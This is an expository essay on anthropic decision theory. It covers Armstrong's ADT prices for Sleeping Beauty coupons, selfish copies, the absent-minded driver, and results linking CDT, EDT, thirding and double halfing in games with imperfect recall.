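People with different credences can accept the same bets, so it may be possible to work out how Beauty should bet without first settling her credence. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is the most developed attempt to do this. According to ADT, the most Beauty should pay for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands tails is either 67p or 50p, depending on how she values her other wakings or copies.

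### From updateless decision theory to ADT

The approach grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there in 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August and notes that Dai had not yet named the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (its memories and sensory data) and has to choose an output. The world may contain several places where the same algorithm receives the same input, and its output will be the same in all of them. It should therefore choose the output that would have the best overall result if given in all those places. For Beauty, this means choosing one response for the single waking on heads and both wakings on tails. She judges that response by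 the odds she started with and doesn't revise them when she wakes.

An agent like this can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, it predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that came up. It chooses the rule with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That rule gives red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same prediction. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post from 2010, summarises the theory as choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility, without first conditioning on what you have observed.

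Another LessWrong post from that year, *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty*, similarly argues that the question about Beauty's credence is unclear until somebody says how her answer will be scored. It compares this to the dispute over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, which ends once people say whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or something heard. If the researchers score Beauty by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true outcome, her best answer for heads is 1/3 when they score every waking and 1/2 when they score her once per experiment. Scoring by squared errors gives the same two answers.

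Bets can be vague too. As commenters pointed out, promising Beauty a dollar for a correct guess leaves open whether she can win it twice. In one of the post's questions, the researchers tell Beauty how the coin landed and ask how surprised she is. The author thought heads should surprise her no more than tails, and a commenter thought it should surprise her more. Asking about decisions doesn't help here, because there is no payoff and she has no decision to make.

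Armstrong set out explicit principles for the approach in six LessWrong posts in the first week of November 2011, including *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), and in a paper from the same year that he revised in 2017. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, he calls anthropic decision theory (ADT) a piece of updateless decision theory (UDT) applied to anthropic problems, and says it needs fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT does.

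### Why Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool

Armstrong objects to anthropic probabilities, which an agent gets by taking her own existence or position into account, but not to giving a fair coin a probability of 1/2. Besides the two ways of counting Beauty's correct guesses, he points to an ambiguity in "I expect to see" when there may be two of me. It could mean that this person will see something, or that someone exactly like this person will.

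He doesn't trust intuition to settle the matter either. Our sense of personal identity helps us plan and stops us from leaping out of a window in the belief that somebody else will hit the ground. But our ancestors were never duplicated or merged, so we shouldn't expect to have good intuitions about such cases.

Armstrong's main argument concerns Dutch books and Cox's theorem, under which any measure of uncertainty meeting certain conditions must follow the rules of probability. These are the strongest reasons for having subjective probabilities at all. They require an agent to update consistently but leave her starting probabilities open, so they don't determine whether she should use SSA or SIA. Armstrong concludes that the usual case for subjective probability no longer applies in anthropic situations. He also points out that Hitchcock's and Briggs's betting arguments assume something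 about how much Beauty, at each waking, values herself at the others.

This conclusion seems too strong. Dutch book arguments don't settle which suspect two detectives should favor at the start, yet nobody infers that detectives have no use for probabilities. Beauty can also wonder what day a calendar would show if she looked at one, and that question has a definite answer.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* offers a way to calculate Beauty's credence in heads that doesn't depend on her preferences. Suppose the researchers wake her at a random time between 8 and 9 o'clock each day, in a room with a clock. If she sees that it is 8:17, she learns that they woke her at 8:17 on at least one day. This is about twice as likely on tails as on heads, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. But the post's author grants that picking a possible world at random, and then a waking within it,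 gives 1/2. The author prefers the first method because it minimises Beauty's total surprise over all her wakings. Someone who averaged her surprise within each experiment would prefer the second.

So an argument meant to be independent of the choice between adding and averaging still involves that choice. This doesn't show that Beauty's credence is meaningless, but it is a reason to ask how much of her betting can be worked out without it.

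### Three principles in place of a credence

Armstrong's first principle is consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. She might make a promise, leave money with a third party, or have herself tied to the mast like Odysseus. If she has access to her own decision procedure, she could rewrite it. Beauty can therefore make a commitment on Sunday that holds at every waking. On Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self to anything, because she won't remember doing so.

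His next principle, irrelevant outside details, is that the history of a problem doesn't matter. If identical agents in two problems face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike. To motivate this, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty a second drug that makes her forget everything before Monday. Someone then offers to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay, because she doesn't need them to decide.

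The last principle is called "irrelevant inside details". It applies when two situations have the same set-up, allow the same combinations of linked decisions, and give each agent the same utility for every combination. Agents who know this should decide the same way in both situations.

| Case | Principles needed |
|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty, where the wakings share their aims | Consistency over time |
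| The incubator, where the copies share their aims | Consistency over time and irrelevant outside details |
| Selfish wakings or copies | Irrelevant inside details as well |

The incubator case needs a second principle because nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment. Armstrong compares it with a case where an original Beauty goes to sleep and the machine then either copies her or doesn't. She would have committed her copies to the best policy. Under the second principle, that history is irrelevant, people the machine creates from nothing should follow that policy too.

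### The price of a coupon on tails

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose also that twice as much money is always worth twice as much to her. Armstrong uses a machine because a perfectly altruistic Beauty would otherwise have to consider the seller's profit.

He begins with a Beauty who has a single impersonal goal, such as making paperclips, and spends all her money on it. On Sunday she considers a policy of buying coupons at price x each. On heads she buys one worthless coupon and loses x. On tails she buys two coupons worth £1 each and gains 2(1 − x). Her expected gain is (1/2)(−x) + (1/2) × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, which is positive when x is below 2/3. She should therefore commit to paying up to about 67p per coupon.

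A Beauty who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare gets the same result. On tails, she gains 1 − x at each of the two wakings, and she adds the two gains. She doesn't have to care about everyone to get this result. She can prefer having a chocolate bar herself to letting Cinderella have it, as long as she doesn't mind which Beauty gets it.

Beauty should pay less if she wants to maximise the average welfare of the Beauties and counts the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people. The average loss on heads is still x, but the average gain on tails is only 1 − x. Her policy is worth (1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so she should pay at most 50p.

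These Beauties both use a probability of 1/2 for the coin and disagree only about the value of two people each gaining a pound. An observer who assumed that both follow CDT might conclude from the coupons they buy that the one who adds the gains is a thirder and the one who averages them is a halfer.

### Who counts in the average

Beauty may also care about people outside the experiment. Suppose she wants to maximise the average welfare of everyone, including 8 other people who exist however the coin lands and never buy coupons. There are 9 people on heads and 10 on tails. If she pays x for each coupon, the average loss on heads is x/9 and the average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/10. These are equal when 10x = 18(1 − x), so her highest price is 18/28, or about 64p.

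With N other people, the price is (2N + 2)/(3N + 4). SSA would give Beauty this credence in tails if her reference class included N bystanders, since her credence in heads would then be (N + 2)/(3N + 4).

| Other people she cares about, or counts in her reference class | Highest price of the coupon, or credence in tails under SSA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.66 |

The people Beauty cares about therefore have the same role as the reference class. Armstrong himself compares a paradox of SSA to a difficulty with average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average welfare. Dependence on a choice of group is easier to accept in preferences, because two people can care about different groups without either being mistaken, whereas two people working out how a coin landed from the same evidence can't both be right to choose different reference classes.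 The preference is still strange, because Beauty would raise her price from 50p to 64p if she found out that 8 people lived on a remote island, although her coupons make no difference to them.

### Two ways of being selfish

So far, the Beauties have wanted the same things as their copies. Selfish copies want different things, because each wants the money for herself. This is an indexical preference, one stated with "I", "here" or "now". Similarly, two nationalists can both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and want different outcomes if they come from different countries.

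Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. A selfish person cares about her future self, but it isn't obvious whether that includes someone who has lost her memories, or someone with exactly the same memories in a different body. To separate the possibilities, he names the incubator's two people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White and makes them otherwise identical. The incubator creates both if the coin lands tails, and only one, with an equal chance of either, if it lands heads.

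If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about the person with her body, so a world that contains only Snow White is neither good nor bad for her. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whichever of the two exists on heads, since that person has her mind, but on tails she still cares only about herself. Armstrong treats these as two kinds of preference and avoids the question of which one reflects the correct view of personal identity.

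The table gives Beauty's utility in each world, in pounds, if everyone pays x for the coupon:

| World | Probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

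For a physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth (1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(0) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4. This is positive for x below 2/3, so her maximum price is the same as that of someone who adds up everyone's welfare. For a psychologically selfish Beauty, buying is worth (1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so she pays at most 50p.

Consistency over time can't justify these prices for a selfish woman, because that principle doesn't apply to copies with different preferences. Armstrong instead uses the principle of "irrelevant inside details". The expected utilities for a psychologically selfish agent are identical to those for an agent who values average welfare, so the two should make the same decision. A physically selfish agent's expected utilities are half those of an agent who adds up welfare, so the same choice is best for both.

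The halving does matter for someone with mixed motives. If she weighs average and total welfare equally, her policy is worth (1/2 − x) + (1 − 3x/2), and she pays up to 60p. If she weighs average welfare and physical selfishness equally, it is worth (1/2 − x) + (1/2 − 3x/4), and she pays only up to 57p.

### Agents who are not identical

The three principles apply to exact copies, who can be sure of deciding alike. To extend the approach to other agents, Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the combinations of decisions they could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true because both agents believe it.

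In a prisoner's dilemma such as the one between the woman and her copy with the buttons, suppose both believe that they will choose alike. Each then finds it better to press, so both press and their belief is true. If they instead believe that they will make opposite choices, each finds it better not to press, so neither does and their belief is false. Of these two beliefs, only the first is self-confirming. CDT amounts to accepting a different self-confirming belief, that the other agent will decide as if the two choices were independent.

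An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then chooses what is best given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the various worlds.

Armstrong also considers Beauties who share an impersonal goal but differ in taste. Each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes it worth an extra 5p to her. They can safely believe that they will decide alike if the price is below 66.7p, where both want to buy, or above 71.7p, where neither does. Between those prices, acting on that belief could make it false, because a Beauty who liked the colour might buy while the other refused. Each therefore has to judge a single coupon on its own, which at even odds is worth 50p or 55p, so both refuse and they decide alike only because they didn't assume that they would.

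Agents who differ may also have several self-confirming linkings to choose from and disagree about which to adopt. Suppose Ann and Bea can't communicate. One arrangement gives Ann £3 and Bea £1, another gives Ann £1 and Bea £3, and without an arrangement they get nothing. ADT doesn't tell them which arrangement to adopt. Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing the gains, and he assumes that one exists. Even in the coupon example, the Beauties might prefer different linkings depending on whether they choose before or after learning if they like the colour. He therefore presents this part of the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory.

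Others working on UDT had the same problem. *SUDT*, which presents a simplified version of the theory, says that nobody had an idea how to solve any games except very symmetric ones. In the discussion of *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, a contributor to UDT sorted its problems into four levels of difficulty. The contributor put uncertainty about one's own position on the first level and considered it solved, but put bargaining and blackmail on the fourth.

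### How much the principles assume

Armstrong anticipates the objection that the principle of irrelevant inside details builds EDT into the theory, because it requires agents to treat linked decisions as one. He replies that even agents who follow CDT would want others to obey the principle, including their own future copies, so selfish agents could think of it as a deal that benefits them all. But wanting others to keep a deal does not by itself give an agent a reason to keep it. For example, each of the two women with buttons would like the other to press, but under CDT neither does.

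The ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem avoids this difficulty if the wakings share their aims. Beauty's commitment on Sunday causes both purchases on tails, so she can follow CDT and still value each coupon at 67p. In the incubator, there was no Sunday, and nobody made a commitment. A halfer who follows CDT considers only the coupon in front of her and values it at 50p. She may agree that memories of Sunday wouldn't be worth buying, but she can still say that a promise binds her only if someone made it. This gives her a principled reason to reject the claim that history is irrelevant, which Armstrong needs her to accept to get her to 67p.

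Whether the theory also relies on a hidden self-locating probability depends on the agent's preferences. An agent with an impersonal goal needs only the coin's original odds, and she gets sensible results even when her existence is strong evidence. Suppose the machine creates one person on tails and nobody on heads. Someone who finds herself alive can be sure the coin landed tails. If she still uses the original odds, her policy of buying at price x is worth (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(1 − x), so she correctly pays up to £1.

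The prices for selfish agents are harder to derive from the coin's probabilities alone. Suppose the machine always creates Sleeping Beauty and adds Snow White only on tails. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty would want to pay at most 50p, while Snow White would want to pay up to £1, because she exists only on tails. But neither woman knows which one she is, and both must name the same price. If they give both women's interests equal weight, buying is worth (1/2 − x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, and the price is 67p again. Equal weights are reasonable, but they don't follow from the coin's probabilities. They look very much like a credence of 1/2 in being each woman, judged from before either existed.

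The two definitions of selfishness also reproduce the dispute between SSA and SIA. If a physically selfish woman drops the world in which she doesn't exist and scales up the probabilities of the rest, heads gets 1/3 and tails gets 2/3, as under SIA. A psychologically selfish woman keeps both heads worlds, so heads stays at 1/2, as under SSA.

An agent's concern for her copies can serve nearly all the functions of a prior. The 2018 post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* illustrates this with a game in which an unlikely event creates many copies of the player. Suppose that in each round there is a 1 in 11 chance that the player becomes 100 people, all of whom keep their memories and play the next round. The probability of being copied is 1/11 under SSA and 10/11 under SIA. An updateless agent who values each future copy by averaging its weight under the two assumptions will seem to learn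 which of them is true. Copies who remember being copied in most rounds bet on being copied again, and those who remember not being copied in most rounds bet against it.

Armstrong doubted in his comments that this result was deep. He pointed out that if the agent cared about her copies in a suitably odd way, the copies would seem to learn by a rule that breaks the laws of probability. Their bets would then reflect what she valued at the start and give no evidence for SSA or SIA.

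### The dispute over selfish agents

When Armstrong first presented ADT on LessWrong, he had all selfish agents decide like people who average welfare, so they paid 50p. A commenter objected with another bet in the incubator. A selfish woman learns that she is in Room 1, which the machine fills however the coin lands, and she can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. The commenter thought Armstrong's rule implied that she should pay 50 cents for it. If she also values the ticket at 50 cents before she learns her room, a bookie can exploit her.

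Suppose that before she learns her room, the bookie offers her a bet that wins $3 on heads, loses $5 if the coin landed tails and she is in Room 1, and loses $1 if it landed tails and she is in Room 2. Her losses on tails average $3, so the bet seems fair. If she then learns that she is in Room 1, he offers her an even-money bet of $4 on tails, which also seems fair if a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents to her. With a small sweetener, she accepts both bets. She then loses about $1 if the coin landed heads, and each of the two women loses about $1 if it landed tails.

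Armstrong's reply to a similar case, with 100 people, was that the average should still include everyone. If the coin landed heads, 99 of them hear "heads", and if it landed tails, only one does. Someone who hears "heads" should clearly pay nearly $1 for a ticket on heads. At price x, the policy of buying after hearing "heads" gains 99 people 1 − x each if the coin landed heads and costs one person x if it landed tails, so the policy is worth following at prices up to 99 cents.

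The same method gives 67 cents for the heads ticket in Room 1. On tails, only one of the two women pays for it, so their average loss is x/2, which equals the gain of 1 − x on heads when x is 2/3. A woman who values heads that highly turns down the second bet, so the bookie's plan fails.

The commenter wasn't satisfied, because on this reading of the rule a selfish agent averages only over the people who might be "me". A woman who knows she is in Room 1 can't be the woman in Room 2, so it is unclear why she should keep counting the other woman. The price of 67 cents is also odd if the machine tosses the coin after it fills Room 1. She would be paying 67 cents for an even chance of $1, just as Lewis's halfer would. Someone who cares about average welfare can explain this price, since her loss matters less in a world with more people, but a woman who wants money only for herself can't.

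Other critics argued that 50 cents was also the wrong price for the original bet on tails. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* poses the question for the incubator in its simplest form, and much of the debate came to focus on a version with gnomes. Each of the machine's two cells contains a gnome, who is there before the toss and advises any human who appears in his cell. He wants his own human to make money and doesn't care what happens if his cell stays empty. Because he exists however the coin lands, he can calculate the bet's expected value in the ordinary way. His cell contains a human half the time on heads and always on tails, so a policy of buying at x dollars is worth (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x). He therefore recommends paying up to 67 cents.

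Armstrong suspected that the gnomes' own situation was affecting their advice, and suggested that the advice might change if there were 2 gnomes on tails but 1 or 50 on heads. A defender of the argument answered that the number of gnomes must not depend on the coin, or the gnomes would face an anthropic problem of their own. This seems right, and as long as the number is fixed, its size makes no difference. With 50 cells and 50 gnomes either way, the chance that a given gnome has a human in his cell is 1/50 on heads and 2/50 on tails, and he still recommends paying 67 cents.

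In his 2017 paper, Armstrong in effect accepts the gnomes' price for physically selfish agents and keeps the lower one for psychologically selfish agents. That removes the conflict, but an agent who wants the money for herself must now decide whether she is physically or psychologically selfish before she knows what to pay.

One critic thought that a selfish agent needs credences. He described two cases in which a fair coin is tossed and there is one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. In the first, the agent gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. In the second, she gives 1/2 to the position on heads and 1/4 to each position on tails. If she just wants to eat a candy bar, a ticket that wins one on tails is worth 2/3 of a bar to her in the first case and 1/2 in the second. ADT uses only the odds of the coin, so it gives the same price in both. Armstrong replied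 that her credences couldn't differ unless something else about the situation did too, such as the bias of the coin. He thought the two sets of numbers came from applying SIA and SSA to the same facts. The critic thought that the numbers describe what she should expect to see, and that a selfish agent has to know this before she can work out what is good for her.

Armstrong has come to think that selfishness is unstable, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to. Dai gives an example in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*. An agent who cares only about her own experiences is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, but the copy will be just as selfish and will take the one. So the agent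 has a reason to make herself less selfish before the copying. Dai thinks an AI might make such a change and keep its current values fixed from then on. A human could instead decide that becoming selfish was a mistake and try to undo it, and Dai doesn't claim to know which would be right.

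## The absent-minded driver

Armstrong's prices depend on whose gains Beauty counts, and it is hard to settle whose she should count when she is selfish. This difficulty doesn't arise if one person makes every choice and receives a single payoff at the end. Piccione and Rubinstein described such a person in the 1997 paper that also contains their version of Beauty's problem.

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. The motorway has two junctions, and he lives off the second. If he exits at the first, he ends up in a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. Exiting at the second gets him home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

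### The plan and the second thoughts

Suppose first that he can't use a coin or dice. If he plans to exit, he will exit at the first junction and get 0. If he plans to drive on, he will reach the motel and get 1, so he plans to drive on.

Then he comes to a junction. His plan takes him past both junctions, so he gives a credence of 1/2 to being at each one. Exiting now seems to be worth (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(4) = 2, which is better than the motel. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. The new reasoning also undermines itself, because a man who reasons this way would have exited at the first junction. This must therefore be the first junction, and he should drive on.

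He can do better in the bar if he is able to randomise. Let p be the probability that he drives on at each junction, with a separate random draw each time. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. He has to randomise at the junctions, because tossing a coin in the bar would only let him pick between always continuing, which is worth 1, and always exiting, which is worth 0.

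Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he reaches the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times, so a thirder, who counts by visits, gives the first junction a credence of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein then let him choose a new p for this junction and any that is still ahead. If a is his credence that he is at the first junction, the new plan is worth

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

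The best p is now (7a − 3)/(6a), which is 1/3 when a is 3/5. He now wants to drive on half as often as he planned, yet a driver who did that from the start would average only 1. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way has p = 4/9. It averages about 1.19, which is less than he would average by tossing a coin each time.

### Deciding one junction at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but lead to no inconsistency. On their account, the driver at a junction can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given, knowing that the same reasoning will apply at both. He can coordinate the two choices only in the bar.

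This is how a thirder who follows CDT reasons. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he exits now, he expects

(3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 8/5.

If he drives on from the first junction, he gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth

(3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 8/5.

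The driver is indifferent between the two acts, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other p has this property, because exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and driving on is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Driving on is therefore better when p is below 2/3, and exiting is better when p is above 2/3.

The second thoughts about p came from counting the choice at the second junction twice. The driver counted it once as the choice he might be facing now, and again as something he would control from the first junction. A thirder who follows EDT makes a similar mistake in Briggs's Dutch book. The four combinations of credence and decision theory can be compared here too:

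| Driver | Probability of driving on that he settles on | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Double halfer, EDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Halfer, CDT | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Thirder, EDT | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Thirder who revises this choice and any later one | 0.444 | 1.185 |

The halfer in the third row divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the junctions on it. If he plans to drive on with probability 2/3, his credence that he is at the first junction is 2/3. Driving on then looks better than exiting, and he settles on a plan that does slightly worse than the best one. As in Briggs's result, the two successful combinations are CDT with thirding and EDT with double halfing.

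### Why Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded

The journal that published the original paper printed several replies with it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) noted that most of the replies arrived at an exit probability of 1/3 by different reasoning. They still saw no single correct way to model the driver. They asked why he should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he may soon face exactly the same circumstances.

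That is a fair question to put to a follower of CDT, but the driver might instead follow EDT and think that any change will apply at both junctions. If he is also a double halfer, he learns nothing about how the trip will end when he reaches a junction, because every trip includes at least one. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p² on the road, as he did in the bar, and again chooses p = 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein also complained that the replies relied on randomising, which a driver may be unable to do. This is a stronger objection to CDT, because a thirder who follows CDT and can't randomise has no stable plan. If he expects to drive on, he prefers to exit, and if he expects to exit, he prefers to drive on. A double halfer who follows EDT can stably plan to drive on, since driving on at both junctions is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0.

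Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to be at the first junction and each taking the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, both drive on with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always drives on. The average payoff is then 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't give himself two different instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anybody would think of the drive this way.

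Their last variant is harder to dismiss. The driver has a program that drives on with probability 2/3, and at each junction he can either accept it or permanently replace it with one that uses another probability, such as 1/3. If he expects to accept at the other junction, accepting is worth 8/5 to a thirder, while switching to 1/3 is worth (3/5)(1) + (2/5)(3) = 9/5, so he seems to have a reason to give up the best plan.

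However, the offer changes the problem, because a program he replaces at the first junction will behave differently at the second and so acts as a small memory. If he replaces the program with probability 1/4 whenever he has the choice, he averages 1.375, compared with 4/3 if he always accepts. His temptation on the road is therefore a sign that he could have made a better plan in the bar.

### Why a single payoff helps

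The driver is a good case for asking what to do instead of what to believe. Everyone in the dispute accepts that, when he plans in the bar, continuing at each junction with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². They disagree about his credence at a junction and about what he controls there, but he can find the best plan without settling either question. Because the same man finishes the trip wherever he ends up, nobody has to decide whether to add or average the gains of different people, or whether the man at the second junction counts as "me".

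*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the problem is also helpful because only the driver's poor memory links his two choices. In Newcomb's problem, the link comes from a predictor, which puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box and leave behind a second one containing $1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both, since your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box.

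In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer start from the idea that you might be in a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If so, taking only the closed box could cause the predictor to fill it. With a credence of 1/2 in being simulated, leaving the other box gains $500,000 on average and costs $500. But this works only if the simulated person wants the real one to have the money. If she is selfish, the dispute about copies arises again.

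### The general results

Several authors have extended the driver's case to any problem in which a single agent forgets things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines an information set as a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart. A policy μ assigns probabilities to the acts available in each information set, and U(μ) is the policy's expected payoff from the outset.

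Under generalised thirding, the agent's credence that she is at decision point h in information set I is

P(h | μ) / Fr(I | μ),

where P(h | μ) is the probability that the policy leads to h and Fr(I | μ) is the expected number of visits to I. Under generalised double halfing, her credence that events will end in outcome z, if z is compatible with a visit to I, is

P(z | μ) / P(I | μ),

where P(I | μ) is the probability of at least one visit. For the driver with p = 2/3, the expected number of visits is 5/3 and the probability of at least one is 1.

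A policy is an equilibrium for CDT with thirding if the agent never expects to gain from a single departure from it. It is an equilibrium for EDT with double halfing if she never expects to gain from a change that applies at every visit to the same information set. The results form a chain:

best policy from the outset ⇒ equilibrium for EDT with double halfing ⇒ equilibrium for CDT with thirding.

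The first step holds because the agent could have chosen the changed policy at the outset. If the change raised her expected payoff, the original policy wouldn't have been the best. The second step uses a link between CDT and the slope of U. Let μ(a | I) be the probability of act a in information set I. Then

∂U/∂μ(a | I) = Fr(I | μ) × (the expected payoff of a under CDT with thirding).

If an act had a higher expected payoff under CDT than one the policy uses, shifting a little probability from the worse act to the better one at every visit would raise U, so EDT would recommend the shift. For the driver, let c and e be his probabilities of driving on and exiting, so that U = c² + 4ce. At the best plan, c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, so the slope of U is 2c + 4e = 8/3 with respect to c and 4c = 8/3 with respect to e. Both slopes equal the expected number of visits (5/3) multiplied by the expected payoff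 of either act at a junction (8/5).

Tewolde and colleagues credit the chain to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that an agent following the best policy can't gain by departing from it just once. Jessica Taylor proved a similar result for agents without memory, that an agent using CDT and SIA can follow any policy UDT can recommend.

The chain doesn't conflict with Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT, because the chain uses a narrow version of EDT. In this version, an agent's choice is evidence only about choices she makes with exactly the same information, so she would not treat her choice in the white room as evidence about her choice in the black room, or vice versa.

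The results matter for the method because they let an agent choose without first assigning a credence. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies them to a problem in which one person makes offers and the other forgets earlier rounds. The equilibria are the same whether the forgetful person chooses a rule in advance or decides when an offer arrives, so finding them doesn't require specifying her beliefs about how many rounds have passed.

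### Stable policies that are far from the best

The arrows in the chain can't be reversed, so an agent can satisfy CDT or EDT at every decision and still do badly. Suppose the driver's home is off the third of three junctions and is worth 6, while every other outcome is worth 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) studies this case and gives the driver's average result as 6c²e, where c is his probability of driving on at each junction and e is his probability of exiting. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, for an average of 8/9. But if he expects always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first junction, and driving on once would only make him exit at the second. The paper therefore counts always exiting as an equilibrium for CDT, though its value is 0. A driver who follows EDT would consider changing his behaviour at all three junctions, and would start to randomise.

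CDT can also fail because a thirder's expected payoff at a junction is higher than the plan's value in the bar. In the original problem, these are 8/5 and 4/3. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that in the bar the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip, but on the road he would refuse to sell it for that. Suppose someone at every junction offers him a lift to a hotel worth 1.4. In the bar, he would judge that he should accept the first lift, because 1.4 is more than 4/3. But at a junction, if he expects to follow his old plan at the other one, he values staying in his car at 8/5 and refuses. The same reasoning applies at the other junction, so he can keep refusing lifts that would leave him better off. A double halfer who follows EDT compares 1.4 with 4/3 and accepts the lift.

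EDT runs into trouble when an agent has to coordinate choices she makes with different information. CDT can also lead to poor coordination. Suppose two copies of an agent share their winnings and each choose A or B in separate rooms. Together they earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose B, switching to A alone would lower their earnings from 1 to 0, so choosing B is stable under CDT. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is also stable, because A and B look equally good to each copy if the other does the same, but it earns them only 2/3 on average.

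If the rooms are identical, the copies are in one information set and EDT solves the problem, because one copy switching to A would mean that both had switched. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that with a single information set, the equilibria for EDT are always the best policies. If one room is red and the other blue, the narrow version of EDT no longer links the choices, and both copies can keep choosing B. The loss has no upper limit, since choosing B remains stable even if choosing A together would earn them a million.

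The only problem is coordination, as in Conitzer's three-day game. If the copies had compared the possible policies before they separated, they would have chosen A.

### Finding the best policy

The driver can easily compare whole policies in advance by maximising 4p − 3p². In larger problems, this comparison can be extremely hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

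One of their proofs turns a standard logic puzzle into a problem about forgetting. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each met by answering at least one of three yes-or-no questions correctly. A condition is drawn at random, and the agent answers its three questions one at a time. She knows which question she is answering but not which condition was drawn, and she earns 1 if she meets it. A policy can guarantee her 1 only if a single set of answers meets every condition on the list. Determining whether such a set exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

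Policies that are merely stable are easier to find. An algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for CDT with thirding in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, if the permitted error isn't too small. For EDT with double halfing, *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves a similar result if the number of acts in each information set has a fixed limit. Without that limit, approximate equilibria for EDT are hard to find too. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues asked whether this difference in difficulty is a reason to prefer CDT with thirding. It is a practical reason for a computer with limited time, but it can't show that the resulting policy is good.

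*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of benchmarks for these problems. The set contains 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes in its decision tree. Some represent agents being tested in simulation, some involve forgetting private data, and others are randomly generated. One of the privacy problems resembles Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed.

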